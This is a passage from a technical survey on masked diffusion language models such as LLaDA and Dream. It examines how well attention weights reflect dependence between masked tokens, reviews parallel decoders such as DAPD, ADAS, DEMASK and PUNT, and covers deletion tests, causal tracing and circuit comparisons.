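Here Y_i is the token that position i will receive, TV is the total variation distance, and both predictions also depend on the visible text. 𝔼 is the average over the model's predictions for j. In the "New York" example, revealing either token changes the other prediction from 50/50 to certain, so D_ij is 0.5.

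Ringel and colleagues describe D as generally asymmetric, like attention. But if all of a model's predictions came from one joint distribution, D_ij would equal D_ji, because both would equal the distance between the joint distribution of the two tokens and the product of their marginal distributions. Any asymmetry in D therefore reflects inconsistency in the model's predictions and doesn't show which position influences the other.

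The second measure, conditional total correlation, applies to a whole set S of masked positions:

$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} H(Y_i) - H(Y_S)$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. It is 0 when the token is certain and 1 for a fair coin flip. The first term adds up the uncertainty of each position on its own, and the second is the uncertainty of all the positions together. Their difference is zero only if the tokens are independent. In the "New York" example, each position has 1 bit of uncertainty and the pair also has 1 bit, so C is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two positions, C is their mutual information.

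Estimating the second term takes many passes. Asadov and colleagues reveal the positions of a set one at a time in a random order, add up the entropy of each prediction just before its token appears, and average the totals over 64 orders. They applied this to blocks of four adjacent positions in LLaDA-8B and Dream-Coder 7B, a version of Dream for programming. In the base models, C averaged about 5 bits when everything after the block was also masked, and about 1.7 bits when only the block was masked. Decoders usually lose less, because they choose positions with high-confidence predictions instead of arbitrary neighbours.

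### What attention to a masked position can carry

A position that attends to a visible word can take in information about that word. A masked position has no word yet, only a vector that the model has built from the surrounding text. This vector may contain a guess about the missing word.

In the first layer of LLaDA and Dream, how a head divides its attention among masked positions makes no difference to its output. Both models encode position only in the queries and keys, so every masked position starts with the same vector and gives the head the same value vector. The vectors at masked positions start to differ only after this layer.

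Attention between masked positions should therefore become more informative in later layers, and two studies suggest that it does. Sahin and colleagues had LLaDA commit eight tokens per step on HumanEval and used attention from a single layer to choose them. Accuracy was 5.5% without attention, 9.8% with the first layer, 15.2% with a middle layer and 20.1% with the last. Kim and colleagues found the same order of layers in a small model trained on artificial data.

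Even in the last layer, the weight from i to j measures how much i attends to j while j is still masked. Revealing a token at j changes j's key and value vectors, and therefore how much i attends to j. Using the earlier weight to estimate influence assumes that if i attends to j while j is masked, the token revealed there will also affect i.

### Recovering a known graph

Kim and colleagues' decoder, Dependency-Aware Parallel Decoding (DAPD), treats masked positions as nodes in a graph and links those that attend strongly to each other. To check whether attention finds the right links, they trained 30 small diffusion models on sequences of nine tokens with a known structure. The first five tokens, X₁ to X₅, are random digits from 0 to 2. The other four follow the rule

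$$Y_i = (X_i + X_{i+1}) \bmod 3$$

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. Each rule ties three tokens together, so 12 of the 36 possible pairs share a rule. Kim and colleagues scored each pair by averaging the attention in both directions over all heads of the last two layers.

Pairs that share a rule received 2.2 times as much attention as other pairs. The AUC, the chance that a random pair that shares a rule scores higher than a random pair that does not, was 0.928. It fell to 0.87 with an average over all eight layers and to 0.73 with only the first layer.

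This is a strong result, but the task is easier than finding dependence in ordinary text. The same positions share a rule in every sequence, so a model can learn these links once and attend by position. In ordinary text, whether the fifth and ninth tokens depend on each other varies with the wording.

### Three dependent tokens with no pairwise influence

The same data show that "dependent" can mean different things. Take one rule, Y = X₁ + X₂ mod 3, and mask all three tokens. The prediction for Y then changes as follows:

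| Revealed tokens | Chance that Y is 0 | Chance that Y is 1 | Chance that Y is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X₂ = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Revealing X₁ alone says nothing about Y, because X₂ could still be anything. The same holds for every other pair, so D_ij is zero throughout. But any two of the tokens determine the third. Each token alone has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and the three together have only twice that, since two free choices fix everything:

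$$C = 3\log_2 3 - 2\log_2 3 = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

A decoder that fills all three masked positions in one step breaks the rule two times out of three, but one that fills any two first and then the third never breaks it.

When all nine tokens in Kim and colleagues' test are masked, revealing any one of them does not change the predictions for the others, so D_ij is zero for all 36 pairs. Attention at that step already separated linked from unlinked pairs with an AUC of 0.923. The weights usefully reflected the structure of the rules, but a high weight between two positions did not mean that revealing one would change the prediction at the other. Treating these weights as influence would have given the wrong attribution for every linked pair.

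Until half of the positions are filled, DAPD doesn't fill linked positions in the same step. After that, it also fills positions whose predictions have a confidence above 0.9. None of X₁, X₂ and Y reaches that confidence until the other two are known, so if all three are linked, DAPD takes three steps to fill them, although two are enough.

The graph can also miss real dependence. A link means that two tokens depend on each other when all the other tokens are known, but a decoder has to choose tokens while the others are still masked. Suppose token A is a fair coin flip, B copies A with probability 0.9, and C copies B with probability 0.9. A and C have no direct link, yet they agree 82% of the time. If a decoder commits A and C together while B is masked, they will agree only 50% of the time. Kim and colleagues accept this risk because they consider such indirect dependence negligible in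 natural language, but they don't measure it.

### Attention and prediction shifts in real text

*DAWN* reports a test on LLaDA-8B answering 100 GSM8K and 100 HumanEval problems. At nine points in each run, the test links two masked positions if the attention from one to the other, averaged over all heads of the last few layers, exceeds a threshold. It then commits the most likely token at one position of a pair and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions at the other position before and after. The median divergence was much larger for linked pairs than for unlinked ones. Results for Dream and other datasets were similar, though the paper shows them only as plots.

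DAWN first removes attention sinks, because otherwise a masked sink would be linked to almost every other masked position and seem to influence them all.

Comparing linked pairs with random unlinked ones leaves two other explanations open. Linked positions are probably closer together, and nearby words depend on each other more regardless of attention. The model may also have been less certain about the tokens it revealed in linked pairs, which would allow larger shifts. Matching the pairs for distance and uncertainty would separate these effects from attention.

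Sahin and colleagues ran a more detailed test on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with 100 problems from each of four benchmarks. The decoder committed eight tokens per step, and they examined five steps of each run:

1. Find the eight masked positions that the decoder is about to commit, and take the one with the most confident prediction as position i.
2. Record how much each of the other seven attends to i in the last layer, averaged over heads.
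3. Reveal only the most likely token at i, run the model again, and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at each of the seven.

This gives seven pairs in each of 500 partly masked texts per model and benchmark. Sahin and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between attention and shift within each text and over all 3,500 pairs. They repeated the calculation over all pairs after multiplying the attention by the revealed token's uncertainty, 1 − c_i, where c_i is the probability the model gave that token.

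| Correlation with the shift | Attention, within one text (mean) | Attention, all pairs | Attention × uncertainty, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaDA | 0.360 | 0.463 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K, Dream | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.823 |
| MATH500, LLaDA | 0.436 | 0.545 | 0.815 |
| MATH500, Dream | 0.316 | 0.298 | 0.806 |
| HumanEval, LLaDA | 0.389 | 0.544 | 0.841 |
| HumanEval, Dream | 0.305 | 0.423 | 0.782 |
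| MBPP, LLaDA | 0.251 | 0.327 | 0.794 |
| MBPP, Dream | 0.204 | 0.284 | 0.791 |

The first column is the best evidence that attention itself carries information about dependence. Within one text, all seven pairs share the same revealed token, so its uncertainty can't explain why some predictions shift more than others. Sinks can't explain it either, since a sink that draws equal attention from all seven positions doesn't affect their ranking. The model's confidence at the seven positions was also almost unrelated to the shift, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.12.

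Distance remains a possible explanation, because Sahin and colleagues don't compare attention with a ranking of positions by distance from i. The correlations of 0.20 to 0.44 are also modest. They suggest that using attention to predict which of two positions will shift more is better than chance but often wrong.

Dream's figures are lower than LLaDA's on every benchmark, though the difference within one text is very small on GSM8K. This may be because Dream predicts each token from the vector one position earlier, while the test uses the attention row at the token's own position.

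### How much of the high correlation comes from uncertainty

Uncertainty alone might produce much of the jump to about 0.8 in the last column, so the jump may be weaker support for attention than it looks. When the model gives a token a probability near 1, its other predictions already reflect that token, so revealing it changes them little.

This can be made exact for a model whose predictions all fit one joint distribution. Before the reveal, the prediction at j is an average over everything position i might contain:

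$$p_j = c_i\, p_j^{\text{revealed}} + (1-c_i)\, r_j$$

where r_j is the average prediction at j if i holds some other token. It follows that

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_j,\, p_j^{\text{revealed}}\big) = (1-c_i)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(r_j,\, p_j^{\text{revealed}}\big) \le 1-c_i$$

Revealing a token with a predicted probability of 99.9% can shift any other prediction by at most 0.001, even if every position attends to it. For a token with a probability of 60%, the limit is 0.4. The KL divergence also shrinks as the token's probability c_i approaches 1. Real diffusion models don't follow one joint distribution exactly, so the limit is only approximate for them.

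The comparison across all 3,500 pairs includes both texts where the revealed token was almost certain and texts where it was not. A score based only on 1 − c_i would reflect that difference without using attention. Sahin and colleagues report no correlation for uncertainty alone in the main text or appendices, so it is unclear how much attention adds to the correlation of about 0.8.

Asadov and colleagues' results suggest that the missing baseline could be high. They predicted a block's total correlation, C, from the uncertainty of its positions, without using attention. The sum of the four positions' entropies had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with C in three of four models. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned Dream-Coder, it was 0.23 to 0.45, mainly because of the results on prose, where the model's predictions were least consistent with one another. A block's total correlation is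 a different measure from the shift at one position, but uncertainty limits both.

In a related decoding experiment in the appendices, replacing the revealed token's uncertainty with the average over all masked positions lowered LLaDA's HumanEval score from 20.1% to 17.1%, a difference of five problems. This suggests that the token's own uncertainty is useful, but both versions use attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether attention helps.

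The test also covers only part of what D_ij measures. Sahin and colleagues always revealed the most confident position and used its most likely token, whereas D_ij averages over all the tokens a position might receive. The most harmful dependence is between positions where several tokens are plausible, as when two positions could hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles".

### Using attention to choose positions

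Sahin and colleagues' decoder, the Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler (ADAS), builds the set of positions to commit one at a time. It starts with the most confident prediction and then scores every remaining position i by

$$\text{score}_i = c_i - 40\sum_{s \in S} A_{is}\,(1-c_s)$$

where S is the set chosen so far. Suppose a candidate has a confidence of 0.90 and gives a weight of 0.02 to a chosen position whose own confidence is 0.50. Its score falls by 40 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.40, to 0.50. A candidate with a confidence of 0.70 that doesn't attend to the chosen position will now come first.

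Without A_is in the formula, every candidate would lose the same amount and the order wouldn't change. All the reordering therefore depends on differences in attention within one text, where the correlation with measured shifts was 0.20 to 0.44. The correlation of about 0.8 doesn't describe how well ADAS distinguishes between candidates.

These differences seem to be useful, since even an imperfect ranking can be good enough to postpone positions that benefit from waiting. In 1,098 of the 4,000 texts, the discount changed which position came second. Sahin and colleagues revealed the first token and compared the position that ADAS postponed with the one it chose instead. The prediction shifted by 0.793 on average at the postponed position and by 0.230 at its replacement. It became more confident in 87% of cases at the postponed position and in 63% at the replacement.

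DAPD and DAWN are stricter and avoid committing linked positions in the same step. DAPD goes through the positions in order of how many strong links they have, weighted by confidence, and skips any linked to one it has already chosen, so it tends to commit the most connected positions first. DAWN also lowers its confidence threshold for masked positions that attend strongly to reliable visible tokens. On LLaDA, predictions linked to a token with more than 90% confidence often matched the final text even when the model was not yet confident in them.

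### Learned estimates of dependence

Instead of relying on attention the model already computes, two methods train a small network to predict dependence. Ringel and colleagues' DEMASK takes the last-layer vectors of Dream-7B, h_i and h_j, and estimates

$$\hat{D}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)\cdot(h_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula is almost the same as for an attention weight, except that it has no softmax. The scores in a row don't have to sum to one, so a position that depends on nothing can have low scores everywhere and has no need for a sink.

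To train the network, Ringel and colleagues masked 100,000 responses at random, revealed one sampled token at a time, and recorded the shift at every other masked position. The network was trained to predict these shifts. Because the training data include many different draws, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average shift, which is D_ij. The network has 26 million parameters and needs no extra passes through Dream once trained.

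The decoder starts with the leftmost masked position. It then adds positions with a confidence above 0.9, choosing the least dependent first, until the total estimated dependence reaches a limit. Ringel and colleagues prove that this limit also bounds the total variation distance between committing the tokens together and sampling them one after another. The proof requires exact values of D_ij and assumes that revealing several tokens together never has more effect than the sum of the effects of revealing each one separately.

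The rule Y = X₁ + X₂ mod 3 breaks that assumption. Neither X₁ nor X₂ affects the prediction for Y on its own, but together they shift it by 2/3. With exact values of D_ij, the limit would let the decoder commit all three tokens at once. The confidence threshold would prevent this here, because each token has a probability of only 1/3.

Ringel and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of cases in ordinary text violated the assumption. They chose the revealed positions at random from whole responses, so many were probably far apart. Violations may be more common among neighbouring words, where one rule is more likely to govern several tokens.

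In *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, Wang, Sharma and Li (2026) train a similar network to predict mutual information. They get more exact training data by trying every possible token at every position. This takes about 730 passes for a Sudoku grid with 81 cells and nine digits, but would take over 25 million for 256 positions and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, as in LLaDA. They tested the method only on Sudoku and protein sequences.

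On 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, the decoder guided by mutual information solved 63.6% in an average of 15.2 passes. Filling one cell at a time solved 61.6% in 53.9 passes, and a decoder that used only entropy solved 61.0% in 15.3. The three success rates are too close to rank with confidence. With about 10 passes, the mutual-information decoder had a clearer lead over the entropy decoder, at 56.2% to 51.2%.

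Both methods learn from measured changes in predictions, so their scores reflect influence more directly than raw attention does. But neither Ringel and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how closely the estimates match the true values on new examples, or whether the estimates do better than attention. Mutual information between two tokens is also zero in the mod 3 case, so a network that estimated it accurately would miss that dependence too.

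### Testing independence by revealing groups

Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, measure the shifts during decoding instead of estimating them. Revealing positions one at a time would take too many passes, so their method, PUNT, reveals them in groups:

1. Sample a candidate token for every masked position and rank the positions by confidence.
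2. Split them into two groups. Temporarily reveal the candidates in the first group, run the model, and drop every position in the second group whose prediction shifts by more than a threshold.
3. Repeat with a different split of the remaining positions.
4. After log₂ n rounds for n masked positions, commit all the candidates that are left.

For 256 masked positions, this takes eight test passes per step. Each split groups the positions by one binary digit of their rank, so any two positions fall into different groups at least once.

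PUNT can detect the mod 3 rule only if a round reveals exactly two of the three variables. If one round reveals X₁ and X₂ together, for example, the prediction for Y becomes certain and PUNT drops Y. If each round reveals only one of the three, no prediction shifts and PUNT commits them all. With 256 masked positions and random ranks, at least one of the eight rounds will reveal exactly two of the three about 98% of the time. With only three masked positions, detection depends on how PUNT divides them.

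To combine its tests, PUNT assumes that if a group of tokens doesn't affect a prediction, no part of the group does. Azangulov and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that revealing a group leaves the prediction at i unchanged if and only if attention from i to the group is negligible in every layer and head. Since attention weights can't be negative, negligible attention to the whole group implies negligible attention to each part.

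The claim is too strong in both directions. A position can attend heavily to a group without being affected by it, for example when a head attends to a sink whose value vector has a very small norm. It can also be affected without attending to the group, if it attends to another masked position that does. The assumption may still hold well enough in practice. In tests on LLaDA, the error from committing tokens together mostly stayed below the threshold, however many tokens PUNT committed at once.

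| Method | Basis for keeping positions apart | Extra passes per step | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPD | Attention in both directions | None | LLaDA, Dream |
| DAWN | Attention after removing sinks | None | LLaDA, Dream |
| ADAS | Attention × uncertainty | None | LLaDA, Dream |
| DEMASK | Learned estimate of D_ij | None after training | Dream |
| Mutual-information network | Learned estimate of mutual information | None after training | Sudoku, proteins |
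| PUNT | Measured shifts after revealing groups | About log₂ n | LLaDA, Dream, proteins |

PUNT's extra passes are worthwhile mainly for long answers, where it can commit many tokens at once. On short mathematics and programming answers, it did no better than simpler decoders with the same total number of passes.

### Why better decoding is indirect evidence

Decoders that use attention often produce better answers in fewer steps. With eight tokens per step, ADAS raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 22.7% to 42.5%. But it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 59.7% with two tokens per step, and from 53.9% to 50.1% with four. Dream also lost accuracy on GSM8K with two and four tokens per step. If attention identified dependent pairs reliably, decoding them in separate steps should have helped at these settings too, or at least not lowered accuracy.

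Some of DAPD's gains have little to do with dependence. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, LLaDA's accuracy was 40.4% with DAPD and 19.4% to 26.0% with three other decoders that filled the answer in four blocks. When Kim and colleagues had the other decoders fill the answer as one block and stopped them from committing end-of-text tokens too early, their accuracy rose to 40.4% to 41.4%, which matched or slightly exceeded DAPD's. DAPD was still much faster, taking 38 steps compared with 105 to 177.

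Spacing may explain part of that speed. Masked positions attend most to their neighbours, so a decoder that avoids pairs with high attention will tend to pick positions that are far apart. When Kim and colleagues put five unrelated trivia questions in one prompt, DAPD worked on all five answers at once and finished in 66 steps. The next fastest decoder was equally accurate but took 124 steps. A rule that kept positions a fixed distance apart could also have worked on several answers at once, without using attention. Azangulov and colleagues found that PUNT did better than such a decoder on two tests of instruction following and conversation. This is evidence that measured shifts help beyond spacing alone, but PUNT doesn't use attention to choose positions.

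A decoder's errors are also a weak measure of lost dependence. Asadov and colleagues counted how often committing a block at once gave different tokens from committing it one position at a time. This count had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.64 with total correlation. A decoder can commit strongly dependent tokens at once and happen to pick a pair that fits. It can also make mistakes that come from the model's predictions for individual positions.

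A mistake also has different consequences in decoding and attribution. If attention links two masked positions that are independent, the decoder fills in one of them a step later, which slows decoding slightly. But someone who uses the same link to explain an answer will report an influence that doesn't exist.

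## Testing attributions by changing inputs and internal states

A tester can check an attribution against measured influence by changing the text, a single attention weight, or the vector at one position. Changing the text is the easiest method and by far the most common.

### Deletion tests

Most of the comparisons on encoders removed or masked tokens in the order of their scores. Two measures are standard. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives its original prediction y for the text x, then

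$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without its top } k \text{ tokens})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid \text{only the top } k \text{ tokens})$$

Suppose a model gives "loans" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 without the two highest-scoring words, and to 0.80 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.10. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the words it ranks highest, and low sufficiency, because those words are nearly enough to produce the prediction. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over texts that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of their tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of how many tokens to keep.

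Testing a ranking by removing tokens can give a different result from testing it by adding them back. Nguyen's rankings for OLMoE beat random orders in 91% of cases when tokens were deleted, but in only 78% when they were revealed.

The best-known flaw of these tests is that removing tokens may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Removing "bank" from "The bank approved [MASK]" leaves "The approved [MASK]". The probability of "loans" may fall because the input no longer identifies who did the approving, or because the sentence is no longer well formed. An attribution method can therefore score well by picking tokens whose removal disrupts the format of the text, regardless of what they contribute to its meaning.

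*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes softer versions of both tests, which set random entries of each token's vector to zero instead of removing whole tokens. For a token with an importance of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps each entry with probability 0.8, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability 0.2. This changes the input more gradually, but a vector with a fifth of its entries set to zero is still not a normal input.

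### How far [MASK] removes the flaw

Masked diffusion models have a better option, because [MASK] is part of their ordinary input. Since LLaDA's training draws the masking probability t uniformly, the chance that a text of n tokens contains exactly k masks is

$$\binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every number of masks was equally likely in the diffusion model's training, so a 50-token text with 45 masks was as common as one with five. BERT was trained with only a small, fixed share of tokens masked, so tests that mask up to 90% of its input are far outside its training conditions.

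This largely solves the problem for LLaDA's base model, but less so for the instruction-tuned version, whose fine-tuning never masked the prompt. If the tester then generates a new answer, the decoder also has to keep the masked prompt positions masked, or the model may fill the deleted word back in. The number of masks still shows how many tokens are hidden, which can be a clue to a name.

Masking one token at a time can also understate a token's importance when other tokens carry the same information, even if the masked input is familiar to the model. For example, a model might give "Italy" a probability of 0.95 in "Rome is old. Tourists love Rome. The city is in [MASK]". Masking either "Rome" might lower this to 0.94, while masking both might lower it to 0.10. Single-token masking would then make each "Rome" look irrelevant. Masking tokens in groups reveals the overlap, but even a 100-token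 prompt has 4,950 pairs to test.

The other limit is that, with bidirectional attention, hiding one token can change the vectors at every position, before and after it. The number of masks holding a place for the answer can also change the vectors at earlier words. For this reason, Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, appended eight masks to each prompt even though the answers were single tokens. If two runs have different answer lengths, differences between their results may come partly from the number of masks.

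Deleting a token shows its total effect through every route in the model. This is the right measure for finding out which words mattered, but it can't confirm that their influence passed through a particular attention weight.

### Re-scoring an answer and generating a new one

After changing the prompt, a tester can either re-score the original answer or let the model write a new one. Nguyen's attribution contract requires re-scoring the original answer. It also requires the test to use the same score that the attribution divided up and to change only features that were eligible for credit, so masking answer tokens does not test an attribution that covers only the prompt.

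Re-scoring detects small changes in probability but, as in the "boot" example, misses influence that works through the model's earlier choices. Generating a new answer includes that influence but is noisier. One different token early on can lead to a completely different text, and with random sampling, two runs on the same prompt may produce different answers. A tester might have to report that "Rome" appeared in 19 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 3 of 20 with the changed one.

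Results from a single pass don't always hold during generation. Park and Jo altered the weights of LLaDA and Dream to make the models give a new answer to a factual question, fitting each edit with all the answer positions masked. In LLaDA, 92% of the edits worked for one-token answers, but 27% worked for four-token answers. Over the same change in length, the success rate for the autoregressive Llama 3 fell only from 98% to 89%.

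They then took edits after which LLaDA predicted every token of the new answer correctly with the whole answer masked, and revealed the first correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. Fitting the edits on partly revealed answers as well raised the success rate for four-token answers from 27% to 73%. These experiments were on editing, but the same caution applies to attribution, because an effect measured with the whole answer masked may change as tokens are revealed.

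### Blocking attention and patching states

Blocking an attention edge stops position i from reading position j and leaves the token at j in place for every other position. There are two ways to do it. Setting the score to minus infinity before the softmax gives j's share of the attention to other positions, which is the side effect that complicates sink masking. The alternative is to subtract j's contribution after the softmax and leave the other weights alone:

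$$\text{attention output}_i \;\leftarrow\; \text{attention output}_i - \sum_{\text{heads}} A_{ij}\, f(h_j)$$

Blocking attention between positions can test claims about attention that deleting a token can't. If masking "bank" lowers the logit of "loans" by 3, but blocking attention from the answer position to "bank" in every layer lowers it by only 1, much of the influence of "bank" probably travels through other positions. The difference of 2 may not measure this indirect influence exactly, because the model can compensate for the blocked attention with information from elsewhere.

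Patching a state means copying a vector from one run into another. In causal tracing, the most common form, a researcher runs the model on the normal input, runs it again with the important words corrupted, and then repeats the corrupted run with one internal vector restored to its clean value. The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

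If the right answer has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the patch, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.5, because the patch restores half of the lost probability. Patching shows at which position and layer the information about a word was available, while deleting the word shows only that it mattered.

Restoring a clean vector in a corrupted run tests whether that vector is enough to recover the answer. Replacing it with a corrupted vector in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two results differ when the model stores the same information in two places, because either copy may be enough on its own and neither is necessary.

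### Two sites of factual recall

Park and Jo traced facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in autoregressive models of similar size, pairing LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four were instruction-tuned. Using facts that each model already got right, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject (the person or thing the fact is about) and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask. They used one forward pass because generating over many steps would mix the contributions of different steps.

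All four models had two sites where restoring a vector helped. The early site was at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, and most of its effect came from the feed-forward networks. The late site was at the answer position in the upper layers, where most of the effect came from attention. Two other methods supported the early site in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Across layers, causal tracing results had rank correlations with a gradient method of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Their correlations with the damage from switching off the feed-forward networks were 0.95 and 0.98.

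The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. For the third of facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best vector recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 77% in Qwen, but 53% in Dream and 31% in LLaDA. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. They conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

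One likely reason is that LLaDA has no causal mask, so every token of a name can attend to the whole name, whereas in Llama only the last one can. Restoring a single token in LLaDA may therefore leave out information held at the others. The editing results fit this explanation, because edits to the diffusion models also worked well at the first token of the subject.

### What attention does in the first layer

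Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B with masks instead of noise. They masked only the answer in the clean input and both the subject and the answer in the corrupted input, so both inputs were the kind of text the model was trained on. They restored vectors at all the subject's tokens together.

| Restored at the subject | Share of the effect recovered |
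|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 0 | −0.02 |
| Feed-forward networks in layers 1–8 | 0.78 |
| Attention in layer 0 and feed-forward networks in layers 1–8 | 0.94 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.94 |

No single feed-forward network in these layers recovered more than about 0.03, so the lookup depends on several of them together. Guo and colleagues propose that first-layer attention brings the wording of the relation (such as "was born in") to the subject's position, and that the feed-forward networks then use the subject and relation together to look up the fact.

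The table is compatible with this account but doesn't establish it. The two separate effects, 0.24 and 0.78, add up to slightly more than the joint effect, so there is no sign that one depends on the other. The restored feed-forward outputs come from the clean run and already reflect attention's effects there, so the 0.78 may include some of attention's contribution.

Guo and colleagues tested what the first layer uses by restoring its attention while letting the subject tokens attend only to certain positions. Attention to the relation words alone recovered 0.199 of the effect, or 84% of what the full attention step recovered. Attention within the subject recovered 21%, and attention to [MASK] recovered nothing. The standard errors are around 0.04, so the 84% is rough, but the ordering is clear.

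The relation words were visible in both runs, and in the first layer their value vectors depend only on the words themselves. Restoring the subject's reads from them can therefore change only the attention weights, which depend on the subject through its queries. The experiment shows that how the subject divides its attention among the relation words carries information about the subject, but not that the model needs the relation's wording at that position.

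A second experiment, on Dream-7B, tests that point more directly. Guo and colleagues gave the model requests for facts such as the director of a named film. They used the vector at the film's title after the first layer to search for the matching fact among four about the same film. Then they subtracted what attention had carried from the relation words (such as "director") to the title's tokens, leaving all other attention weights unchanged. As controls, they subtracted what attention had carried from random other words, scaled to the same total attention or to the same vector length. Some requests named two films, either with each film next to its relation or with both films first ("the director of the former and the composer of the latter").

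| Correct fact chosen (%, chance is 25) | One film | Two films, side by side | Two films, former/latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.3 | 59.1 | 42.5 |
| Reads from relation words removed | 27.1 | 25.3 | 25.4 |
| Random reads removed, equal attention | 57.6 | 59.5 | 42.0 |
| Random reads removed, equal length | 54.4 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Removing the reads from the relation words reduced the search's choice of fact to about chance, though the vector still identified the right film every time. In requests about one film, replacing those reads with ones for a different relation made the search choose that other relation's fact 56% of the time, up from 15%. This is unusually good evidence that particular attention reads carry particular content, but it only shows what the vector contains, not whether Dream would have answered the question differently.

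### From the subject to the answer

Guo and colleagues also found a second peak in LLaDA, around layers 18 to 25, when they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. To test how the two peaks were related, they restored one group of layers at the subject while holding the other at its corrupted values. Restoring the early layers recovered 0.946 of the effect on its own, but only 0.019 with the late layers held corrupted. Restoring the late layers recovered the full effect whether or not the early layers were held corrupted. The late layers therefore pass on a result that the early layers produce.

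When they instead restored the vector at the answer's [MASK] position, it had almost no effect until about layer 25. Between layers 25 and 28, the effect moved from the subject to the answer position. Only attention can move information between positions, so the answer position's attention matters most in these layers, which is consistent with the late site that Park and Jo found. An attribution that averages the answer position's attention over all 32 layers gives these layers about an eighth of the weight.

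Dream showed a similar sequence, except that attention at the relation words also had an effect in layers 18 to 23, so some of the information may reach the answer through them. In LLaDA, the sequence also held when Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the answer visible. The visible answer then took over the subject's role, even though the words it had to be combined with and the gap to fill both came earlier in the sentence.

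### Tracing over several denoising steps

*TimeROME-DLM* extends causal tracing to a whole generation. It adds noise to the subject at every step, restores one vector at one layer and step, and then lets the decoder continue by itself. The score is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer at later steps, with nearer steps weighted more heavily.

In LLaDA-8B, patching had the largest effect at steps 1 and 2 (of eight, numbered from 0) and in layers 8 to 19. This was when the patch replaced the full vector at a position; patching only the output of attention or of a feed-forward network had a much smaller effect. The paper contrasts this result with earlier work that located facts in feed-forward networks.

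The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The full vector at layer 12 contains everything that layers 0 to 12 have added to it, so patching it shows where the information has arrived but not which component supplied it. Guo and colleagues likewise found almost no effect from any single feed-forward network but a large effect from eight together. Part of the advantage of early steps may also reflect when tokens are committed, because once the decoder has committed a wrong answer in the corrupted run, a later patch cannot change it. The heatmap averages only eight facts, all about invented authors.

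### Circuits before and after diffusion training

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares how models solve four tasks other than factual recall before and after conversion to diffusion. It pairs Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. For each task, the study used a gradient method to find the 1,000 most important connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks, which together form a circuit. These connections link parts of the model, not positions in the text, so a circuit doesn't show which words the model used.

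Two of the tasks are working out who received an object in a short story and naming a year later than a given one, and both depend mainly on earlier text. The other two are building an equation that reaches a target number (Countdown) and filling a gap in a sentence, which require planning or text on both sides. Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit. Depth is the average layer, weighted by importance.

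| Task | Models | Overlap | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Qwen → Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen → Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | Qwen → Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
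| | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

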